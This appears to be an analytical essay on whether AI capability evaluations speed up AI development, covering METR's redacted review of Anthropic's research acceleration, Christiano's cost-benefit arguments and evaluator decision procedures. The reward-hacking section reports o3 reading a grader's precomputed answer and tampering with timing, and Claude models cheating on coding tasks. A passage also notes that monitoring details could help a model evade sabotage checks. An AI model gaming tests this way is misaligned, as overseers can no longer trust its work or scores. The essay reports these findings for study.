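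The estimates could be wrong in either direction. The index favours tasks with easily checked answers, which could exaggerate progress, and Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. But growth in the index has sometimes understated real-world effects, some growth rates had risen again recently, and automating more research could speed up progress further.

### What Anthropic removed

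METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic let METR publish its highest-level conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. thezvi notes that the cuts included the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic also removed METR's detailed description of its data but left the summary. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* adds that the redactions limited how METR could communicate more detailed estimates of the acceleration.

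METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. The table or the text describes every redaction that mattered to METR's conclusions, so readers can at least see where the argument has gaps. But METR found some redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to hide. Even when readers know that a conclusion depends on missing evidence, they may not be able to tell how strongly that evidence supports it.

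Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." In a statement quoted by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of the company's safety work, said that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster." He argued that this would worsen the risks METR was worried about.

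The roadmap argument is sound for some of the material, because a history of which changes made training most efficient could save a rival months of experiments. The argument is weaker for other information METR saw. Records that credit progress to particular staff would help competitors recruit them, which could hurt Anthropic without speeding up the field much. Forecasts of an unreleased model's scores could interest investors, since Anthropic was preparing to go public.

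Readers can't tell which redactions were made for safety and which for commercial reasons when Anthropic explains them all together. METR's table would be more useful with another column where Anthropic had to give its reason for each redaction and METR could say whether it agreed. A company could still call a commercial secret a hazard, so someone with access to the full text would need to check the stated reasons.

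The roadmap argument hardly applies to Anthropic's August risk report. Brinsa compares the public version, which stated that AI had not yet sped up research "by a factor of 2", with the private version that METR read. Anthropic's private central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

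An official who has to decide whether a doubling has occurred would want to know that an estimate is 1.97, and a rival can't use that number to build a better model. Anthropic also had the right to redact METR's review of the August report, and it left these figures unredacted in November, so by then it evidently did not consider them too dangerous to publish.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. According to KSL, METR thought the public version understated the acceleration overall.

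### What an outsider can check

The table shows how far a reader can verify METR's main findings.

| Finding | What it depends on | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores are rising 1.9 times as fast | Scores of released and unreleased models | Test the released models and estimate a trend |
| Training compute does not explain the acceleration | Anthropic's internal figures | Compare with outside estimates of computing power |
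| AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration | Internal data, interviews and METR's judgement | Very little |
| Staff feel about 12 times as productive | Informal polls | Very little, but METR gives the polls little weight |
| No significant bottleneck is visible for 12 months | Analysis that Anthropic redacted | Wait and see whether progress continues |

Outsiders can only partly check even the benchmark trend. thezvi points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with the Mythos models, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The unreleased models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, make that explanation much harder to defend. Their training runs ended between July and October. If Anthropic releases them, outsiders could test whether they perform as METR reported, but only months after the information was most needed.

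thezvi also infers that METR had a stronger case than the one it could publish. This may be right, but "most informative" does not necessarily mean "most alarming". METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. An outsider with the full text might therefore reach a different conclusion in either direction.

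METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. One reason to trust it is that it is funded by donations. Another is that, according to thezvi, its team had not expected substantial acceleration, so it was not simply confirming what it already believed. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, had expected AI to raise the pace by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. But METR depends on developers for access and tokens, and Anthropic's staff did part of the analysis.

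The redactions can leave a reader less confident in METR's conclusion, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an official initially thinks there is a 50% chance that progress has roughly doubled. METR would report a doubling 80% of the time if it had happened, and 30% of the time by mistake if it had not. After reading that METR found a doubling, the official should put the chance at 0.8/(0.8 + 0.3), or 73%. If METR published its evidence and other researchers caught two-thirds of such mistakes, the official should put it at 89%. An official who needs 80% confidence to require stronger safeguards would therefore act only if the evidence were published.

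### The March review

METR's review of another Anthropic document earlier in the year had much less missing from it. In March, METR (2026) assessed the company's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, about the risk that the model might covertly undermine the people relying on it. METR reviewed the 11 February version and a revision it received on 3 March, and published both reviews with an appendix explaining how they differed.

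Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy, which included five passages withheld from the public (METR, 2026). METR also had plenty of public evidence, such as the system card for Opus 4.6, outside research, and its own measurements of how long a task the model could complete. Another evaluator could repeat those measurements on the released model. In the autumn, by contrast, METR was studying models that outsiders could not use, and its most important evidence was about how Anthropic made them.

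Much of the difference is probably due to the subject. An evaluator judging sabotage risk examines a model's abilities and behaviour, and the monitoring meant to catch sabotage. Details of the monitoring could help a model or an attacker evade it, but they would not help a rival train a stronger model. An evaluator explaining an acceleration has to examine the inputs to training, and a rival could use almost any precise answer.

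The number of redactions can be a misleading measure of openness. METR reviewed the automated-research section of Anthropic's February risk report and found no specific redactions that the company had asked it to comment on. But the section relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that the public could see only in summary. The full evidence was never in the document, so Anthropic did not need to redact it. METR did not assess whether leaving it out was appropriate.

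### Critics and defenders

Brinsa mainly objects that METR controlled the conclusions of the November report while Anthropic controlled the evidence. A model can help build its successor before the public knows it exists, so delaying disclosure leaves less time for oversight. This objection applies even if every redaction is justified, because a conclusion that arrives after the next model is in use can't affect whether the company builds it.

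thezvi would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as the price of getting a report at all, and praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation. This is a reasonable defence. No law required Anthropic to give METR this access, and a company that expected to lose control of its secrets might have refused. Without the report, the public would have had only the company's own estimates, one of which METR considered too low.

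Anthropic could still show others the information it must hide from rivals. thezvi endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and proposed that legislators see the full report and whatever else the company and its chief executive know. Legislators could then judge the evidence without publishing it. But a subpoena might make other companies less willing to cooperate with evaluators. Congress could reduce that problem by demanding the underlying information from every large developer, whether or not it had invited METR in.

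On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee responsible for business and technology, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. Faisal (2026), in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*, writes that Anthropic could instead justify each redaction.

Anthropic did neither. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* and gave the same two reasons for all the redactions. White accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify and called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess."

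The committee replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026), which asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne argued that the case against publishing the report did not apply to showing it privately to a parliamentary committee. Byrne also thought Anthropic's reasoning reinforced the concern that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

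Byrne's distinction is right because a parliamentary committee does not train models. Giving it the evidence would speed up rivals only if the evidence leaked, and Anthropic could reduce that risk by letting members read the report in a secure room without taking copies. If the company refused that, it would need to support its roadmap argument with a reason to expect a leak. Commercial secrecy alone would be a much weaker reason to keep the evidence from officials responsible for public safety.

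### Which standard the report meets

The published report fails the strictest of the three standards, under which an evaluation must not make any developer's model more capable or make it arrive sooner. Other companies can learn from the report that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, that extra growth in training compute was not the cause, and that METR saw no obvious barrier to going further. This gives them a reason to invest more in using AI for research, even without instructions for doing so.

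For Anthropic itself, the report probably comes close to meeting the second standard, no marginal help. The data were the company's own, its specialists helped with the analysis, and McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his. The full report could still have told Anthropic something new, because its researchers were unsure how to interpret the evidence. An outside analysis of bottlenecks is the part most likely to help a developer decide what to fix, and the redactions did not keep it from Anthropic.

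Large rivals probably gained little from the public version either. They already use AI heavily in research, and OpenAI is openly trying to build an automated researcher. Anthropic had published signs of acceleration before METR did, including an estimate of at least 1.5 in its Opus 5.5 system card about six weeks earlier. The news might still push competitors to hurry, but the redactions removed the evidence most likely to help them do so. A smaller developer may have learned more because it has less experience to compare with METR's findings. It would still have to work out how to get the same results.

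The unredacted report would probably fail the second standard for any rival that lacked Anthropic's methods. Publishing it would increase both s, the number of months by which safeguards arrive sooner, and c, the number of months by which dangerous capabilities arrive sooner. Sharing it confidentially with people who can act on it, such as Byrne's committee, could increase s with much less effect on c.

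## Weighing the benefit against the acceleration

Even a well-designed evaluation will usually help some developer a little, so the evaluator has to judge whether the result does enough good to justify that help. Paul Christiano made the best-known case that it usually does while he was running the Alignment Research Center, which then included METR under the name ARC Evals.

In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano (2023) argued that evaluators should share their tasks, their results and detailed accounts of what models do well and badly. He argued that they should also share small improvements in agent design that they could not separate from the results. He accepted that sharing might bring more investment into AI.

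### What a day of acceleration costs

Christiano starts his estimate of the downside of acceleration with language-model agents, programs in which a language model works through a task in steps and uses tools. In 2023 companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models. If they neglected agents, easy improvements would pile up until someone had a reason to make them all at once. Making some of them early would leave fewer for later. Christiano guessed that speeding up progress by one day in this way would slow later progress by half a day, though he thought anything from 0 to 0.9 days was plausible.

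Christiano also guessed that an extra day is worth about twice as much once AI is very powerful. Researchers can then study systems closer to the dangerous ones, and governments pay more attention.

Let r be the number of days returned later for each day of acceleration, and v the value of a later day compared with a present one. Speeding up by one day is then worth rv − 1 present days. With r = 0.5 and v = 2, the net benefit is zero because the half-day gained later is as useful as the day lost now, although dangerous AI still arrives half a day sooner. The table shows the result for other guesses.

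| Days returned later (r) | Later day worth the same (v = 1) | Worth twice as much (v = 2) | Worth four times as much (v = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −1.5 | −2 | −3 |
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

Across Christiano's range for r, the trade's result varies from losing a full day to gaining 0.8 of a day, so the break-even result depends heavily on r. The return can also be negative. Speeding up every kind of progress by a day must bring dangerous AI forward by exactly a day, so the average return across all kinds is zero. Christiano expected positive returns in neglected areas and negative returns where investment was already high.

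*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a 2023 essay answering earlier arguments by Christiano, takes the opposite view, arguing that progress compounds, so a small push now could bring a catastrophe much closer. In the discussion below the essay, one of its defenders gave the example of a discovery that attracts an extra $2 billion of investment, which grows by 20% a year and reaches $12.4 billion after ten years.

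A safety researcher replied that exponential growth does not have this effect on dates. Suppose total investment is $100 billion and also grows by 20% a year. With an extra 2%, the field reaches every later level about 40 days earlier (ln 1.02/ln 1.2 years), even a decade later. The same is true whenever the speed of progress depends only on the level already reached. The deadline moves forward by however long the field would have taken to make the same gain, which is the r = 0 case in the table. Compounding would make things worse only if the early gain attracted effort that the field would not otherwise have received.

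The essay has a stronger argument against excusing a small acceleration because someone else would soon have caused it. If 50 evaluations each bring dangerous AI forward by two days, the total is 100 days, even though each evaluator can truthfully call their own effect small.

### Why Christiano thought the benefits were larger

Christiano's self-described wild guess was that sharing information about capabilities does, overall, 5 to 10 times as much good as harm. The ratio is this high mostly because Christiano thought realistic improvements in understanding could cut the risk from AI by tens of percent. Developers who underestimate their models spend too little on security, and even a careful developer may wrongly assume that a model can't tell a test from real use. Governments also respond to dangerous capabilities, and unless there is a disaster, they depend on measurements to learn about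 them. If better understanding cut the risk by 20%, a ratio of 5 to 10 would mean that the acceleration raised it by 2% to 4%.

Besides the later slowdown, Christiano had three other reasons to expect little harm. The people keenest to build stronger AI were already pushing so hard that extra enthusiasm would add little. They also knew the models from daily use, so published results would mainly inform outsiders. And progress had come mostly from larger scale and better efficiency, not from detailed knowledge of what models could and could not do.

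Christiano added that ideas prompted by such a picture tend to occur to several people anyway. Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to reason step by step, appeared several times independently within two months of GPT-3's release. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* uses the same example to argue the opposite, because the technique took years to become widely known and companies began training models to use it only after that. Both accounts can be true, since publicity may have determined when the technique made models stronger even though several people had the idea early.

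Nobody has measured the benefits or the cost. Under this ratio, the benefits would still at least equal the cost if it were five times Christiano's estimate, but they would not outweigh the cost if nobody acted on the information.

### Reward hacking came first

Another reason Christiano didn't worry about better agents was that they seemed a safe way to build powerful AI. Agents of the 2023 kind took steps that a person would approve of individually, and nobody trained them to maximise a measurable goal. He therefore thought agents might become as useful as people before there was any serious reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task.

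This expectation was wrong. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes tests of OpenAI's o3, run when agents could not yet do most of a skilled person's work. Asked to write a fast program, o3 wrote one that found the answer the grader had already calculated and interfered with the timing. METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time. o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on a broad set of software tasks, but in every run of one AI research task. On another task, asking it not to cheat made almost no difference.

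Models have become more useful since then and still cheat. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of METR's runs on an early set of coding tasks. The coding company Cursor had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro. The reviewing model judged that Claude had retrieved a known fix in 63% of the successful attempts. Studies disagree about whether stronger models cheat more often.

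The likely reason is a change in how developers make agents. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, predicted in reply to Christiano that companies would train whole agents by reinforcement learning in complicated environments, and that such agents would be hard to audit. Christiano expected such training to make at most a marginal difference. Developers have since trained on very large numbers of automatically graded tasks, and Rogero cites research that links reinforcement learning to more reward hacking.

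So the argument that better agents are good for safety is now much weaker. The argument for knowing what models can do doesn't depend on it, as Christiano pointed out at the time. If anything, reward hacking strengthens the argument for knowing what models can do, because METR discovered cases of it while running capability tests and outsiders could read the transcripts.

It also affects the value of later time. METR warned that reward hacking might hold back automated safety research more than automated capabilities research, because success in capabilities research is easier to measure. AI would then help safety researchers less in the period when Christiano expected their time to be most valuable. If v were 1.5 instead of 2, a return of half a day would no longer break even.

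### Payback and publicity since 2023

Christiano's estimate of r also looks too high for 2026. It relied on agents being neglected, but developers now spend heavily on them. METR's finding that AI itself has sped up Anthropic's research is another reason to lower the estimate, because a better model today can speed up later progress. METR saw no bottleneck that would slow the company over the next year, though it was not confident about this. A return near or below zero now seems more plausible than half a day. Even in 2023, Christiano thought that further accelerating AI in general was harmful on balance.

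The premise that time is more valuable later has held up better. In 2023 neither California nor New York had a law on frontier models, and no outside evaluator had the access that METR has now. More people could use an extra month today, and they would have more to work with than in 2023.

People disagree about whether published results mainly inform outsiders. *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* (2026), by someone who wrote one of METR's test tasks, argues that METR's graph of the length of tasks AI can complete has helped investors and AI companies more than the public. In January 2026, two partners at Sequoia, a venture capital firm, cited the graph as a reason to bet on agents. The essay compares the graph to Moore's law, the prediction that computer chips would steadily become more powerful. Gordon Moore said his prediction became self-fulfilling because companies invested enough to keep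 up with it.

One reply to *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* was that METR published the graph in March 2025, so it can't have influenced the earlier models from which METR drew the trend. This is correct, but it doesn't rule out an influence on later models. A METR researcher, speaking personally, answered a similar worry by saying that if the graph mainly drove investment, companies would ask METR how to make their agents better, and their plans would set targets for task length. An employee of a leading developer added that customers choosing a model don't know or care about such results.

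These replies make it unlikely that developers use the graph to guide their work. They don't cover investors, whom the graph can influence just by convincing them that the trend will continue. Still, a citation in an investor's essay is weak evidence that the money would have gone elsewhere without the graph. METR has also tried to limit the graph's effect by not publishing a leaderboard or colouring the models by company.

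### The unilateralist's curse

Christiano thought that small groups should not act against the consensus on risk, and believed that most safety researchers favoured sharing. The concern is a problem that Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe mathematically. Several people can each take an action that affects everyone, and all of them want only what is good for everyone. If each has a probability p of wrongly thinking a harmful action beneficial, and their errors are independent, the probability that at least one of N people takes it is

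P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose publishing a result would do harm equal to one standard deviation of the evaluators' errors. If those errors are normally distributed, each evaluator has a 16% chance of thinking publication worthwhile. If four evaluators hold the result, the chance that at least one publishes it is about 50%, and with five it is 58%. If the five voted and followed the majority, the chance of publication would fall to 3%.

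Evaluators may be unable to hold a vote, since describing the result to the voters could spread it. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each person could then require a larger estimated benefit before acting. Under their assumptions, each member of a group of four should act only if the estimated benefit exceeds one standard deviation of the error.

The curse also applies in reverse, when any one party can block something good. If publishing would do as much good as it did harm in the example, and three parties each have a veto, the chance that at least one wrongly blocks it is 40%. A developer's right to redact an evaluator's report is a veto of this kind.

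Critics object that people who defied the majority have often done good, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues that they usually do. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly favour their principle, and discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most of Ellsberg's colleagues would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the vote could extend beyond those able to act, for example to everyone affected.

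### Cotra's survey

In 2023 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, tried to find out whether funding better measurements would be a case of the curse. Cotra was about to launch two calls for proposals, one for benchmarks of AI agents and one for other research on the real-world effects of language models. Cotra expected this work to bring superhuman AI sooner but thought the benefits outweighed the acceleration.

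Cotra sent a survey to 47 senior people who had worked full time on reducing catastrophic risk from AI for several years, and 30 replied. Eleven were positive about the plan and 14 leaned positive. Four had no idea, one leaned negative, and nobody gave the most negative answer. Many found the question hard, and 11 of the 30 said their first instinct was to feel torn.

Low turnout can't explain the majority, because 25 of the 47 people, or 53%, would still have been in favour even if all 17 who did not reply had been opposed.

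The choice of respondents is a more serious limitation. Cotra tried to include different schools of thought, but everyone worked in one small field and many had heard the same arguments, so they may have shared errors that a vote can't correct. The invitation also stated Cotra's own opinion, although it linked to a summary of the risks and benefits. The respondents included Christiano, who is married to Cotra, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. The survey did not include the public. It is good evidence that Cotra was not acting against the field's judgement in 2023, but weaker evidence that the judgement was right.

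Two respondents allowed Cotra to publish their doubts, which are more informative than the totals. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered "no idea". He saw a good chance that evaluations would give false reassurance or fail to measure the real problems. Even if evaluations worked, he thought nobody had a workable plan for what to do after finding dangerous capabilities. He would have preferred work on hard limits on capabilities, with evaluations to check that developers kept to them.

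Habryka leaned positive, but worried about how much the grants would fund research on stronger agents. A $5 million training run on many game environments seemed bad, while runs under $1 million were probably acceptable. A funder can address this concern about acceleration by limiting spending. Soares's objection is harder to address because a result that nobody acts on has no value, even if the evaluation accelerates nothing.

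### Who would use the result?

Charlie Steiner, an alignment researcher, later similarly challenged people who consider capability benchmarks safety work. Steiner did not need to know how good models were at machine learning, and could not see what legislators would do with the information. But Steiner thought a test that showed where to improve would clearly help someone building an AI to do machine learning research. Steiner made an exception for tests of biological weapons knowledge, because a company that uses them to make its product safer also serves the public.

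One person answered that rules need thresholds, and that many policymakers would support strict rules if they thought AI would be important. Another had talked to many people in the technology industry who thought AI was mostly a fad. This person said the doubters needed proof, but admitted that the same proof could persuade them to invest. A third thought that tests of AI research would show when AI could take over much of safety research.

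The best suggestion was to ask politicians and their staff what result would change their minds. Someone objected, probably correctly, that people are bad at predicting their own reactions, but the evaluator still learns something useful if an official can't name any such result.

### What developers already know

Another answer to Steiner was that developers have internal tests, so they gain little from a public one, while everybody else learns from it. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports this for the largest companies. Anthropic supplied METR with far more benchmark scores than METR could have produced, and the company's February risk report relied on private tests of AI research. In the earlier example with 16 variants, a noisy outside test added almost nothing for a developer that already had an accurate one.

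But large developers also use outside tests such as FrontierMath and Arena's evaluations, which they would have little reason to do if their internal tests measured everything they needed to know. Arena can offer votes from a large number of real users, which a company can't easily reproduce before a release.

Internal evidence can also be poor evidence for a safety decision. When METR reviewed the February report, it found that Anthropic's survey of its own staff provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because the sample was small, the questions were not detailed enough, and METR's earlier research had shown that people judge such things poorly. A developer can therefore be very good at identifying which of its models is stronger but still need outside help to determine whether any of them is dangerous.

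The reply also covers only some of the ways an evaluation can help developers. A developer with good internal tests gains less from an outside score or analysis of weaknesses, but it still benefits when a public result attracts investors. The reply doesn't apply to smaller companies that have no such tests.

### Decisions that results have changed

Soares's objection would be much weaker if evaluation results regularly changed what companies and governments do. This has happened in a few cases. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than any earlier model, because its tests could no longer rule out that the model would substantially help people with basic technical training to make weapons such as biological ones. Anthropic applied these safeguards without having established that the model could do this.

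The NSA's December 2026 warning about cryptography also followed from something companies learned while testing models, but the agency was responding to specific weaknesses, not to a measurement of the models' capability.

Anthropic's announcement in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated research is harder to interpret, because it came five days after METR's report but Anthropic gave a different reason for it. METR's report also can't explain the essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, because Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* dates the essay to 12 September, when METR was still at work.

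Governments have used evaluations, but the results haven't visibly changed their decisions. According to Open Philanthropy, the British and American AI safety institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before release with benchmarks funded through its 2023 call. Both models were released, which may have been the right decision but doesn't show that a worse result would have prevented it. California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice require companies to assess their models, but nobody seems to have traced either to a particular score. The Indian Express reports that President Trump disagreed with the slowdown Amodei called for.

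Evaluations have changed some companies' safeguards, but there is little evidence that they have changed laws. Christiano's guess that better understanding could cut risk by tens of percent therefore looks optimistic so far. Evaluators can make a benefit more likely by choosing tests whose results someone has already promised to act on.

### A procedure for deciding

The following steps put these considerations in an order that lets an evaluator stop early.

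1. Name the decision that the result could change. Write down who will make it, by what date, and what result would lead them to choose differently. If no result would, don't run the evaluation for safety reasons.
2. Estimate the marginal help for each route by which an evaluation can speed up development. Do this separately for the tested developer, its strongest rivals and smaller companies, and count similar evaluations together.
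3. Choose the least revealing release that still lets the decision-maker decide. If even that release helps developers more than the decision is worth, change the test or drop it.
4. Consult others before starting. Include people likely to object and people with no stake in the developer, and collect their answers before telling them what anyone else thinks. Follow the majority unless there is a specific reason not to, but don't give every participant a veto.

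The comparison in step 3 needs rough numbers. If a result has a 10% chance of bringing safeguards forward by 30 days, its expected benefit, s, is 3 days. This has to exceed c, the acceleration.

### A biological uplift trial

Suppose an evaluator plans a year-long laboratory trial of whether current models help novices with the steps for making a virus. Companies will release several new models in that time, so the results will come too late to inform the decision to release the models tested. They could still help a government decide whether developers may publish the weights of similarly capable models, or help a company decide whether to keep relying on its faster tests. The government might agree beforehand to restrict publication unless the trial rules out a fivefold increase in novices' success.

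The evaluation gives developers little additional help in building stronger models. A developer can't use a year-long trial to choose between model variants, and five laboratory tasks provide little to train on. A model's ability to help novices grow viruses is also unlikely to attract investors. Developers would benefit most from the records of where models gave bad advice, since correcting that advice would also improve the model for legitimate biologists. Those records could also help an attacker.

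The evaluator can publish the design, the number of participants, the success rates and the range of effects that the trial rules out. The government doesn't need the conversations to make its decision, so only reviewers who check the analysis should see them, except that the developer should see particular exchanges if its safeguards failed. Biosecurity specialists are the most important people to consult, because the main hazard is misuse rather than acceleration.

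With c close to zero, even a small chance of changing the decision justifies the acceleration. It is harder to judge whether the trial is worth its cost and the wait. If the government has to decide within three months, the evaluator should use a faster test, even though it will be less realistic.

### A suite of AI research tasks

The same procedure gives a less favorable answer for a suite of AI research tasks. In its 2025 call for proposals, Open Philanthropy wanted such tasks to take experts days or longer, and preferred finely graded scores and opportunities for the model to use feedback. These features also make the tasks more useful for training models, though Open Philanthropy required evaluators to keep representative private test sets.

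An evaluation might inform a decision about whether a company has to strengthen its security and oversight before it uses a model to help build the next one. The evaluator should ask the official responsible for that decision to commit to a score that would trigger the requirement. Without that commitment, there is a serious risk that only developers will use the result.

Suppose the official commits, and the expected benefit is the 3 days calculated above. In the example with 16 variants, where ability rises by 2 points a month, an accurate score for every variant is worth about 48 days of progress to a developer with no tests of its own, and between 2 and 3 days to one that already has an equally good test. A pass mark 6 points above the average is worth about 2 days to the first developer and probably less to the second.

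Giving a leading company accurate scores for every variant would therefore barely be justified, and for a company without tests the acceleration could far outweigh the benefit. The 48 days would matter less if that company were well behind the leader, which would still reach the dangerous capability first. Reporting only whether each variant passes is better, and testing only the model the company has committed to is better still.

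Publishing the tasks would add to the acceleration. A large developer could buy similar ones, but smaller companies would get them free, and everyone would learn which skills the evaluators consider most important. The evaluator should keep the tasks private and send the full result to the official. The company should learn only whether it passed, unless it needs more detail to repair a safeguard.

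The evaluator could tell the public how many of the tested models reached the threshold, without giving their names or scores. ARC Evals did something similar in 2023, when it published how many of its agents had completed each task. Withholding names and scores makes it harder for companies to compete for first place, but investors would still learn that AI research is becoming easier to automate. If that news alone would make dangerous AI arrive more than 3 days sooner, the evaluator should report only to the official.

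The people consulted should include some who share Soares's doubts, because the case for this suite depends almost entirely on someone acting on the result. If most of them think the official will not act, the evaluator should try to get a firmer commitment before building the tasks.
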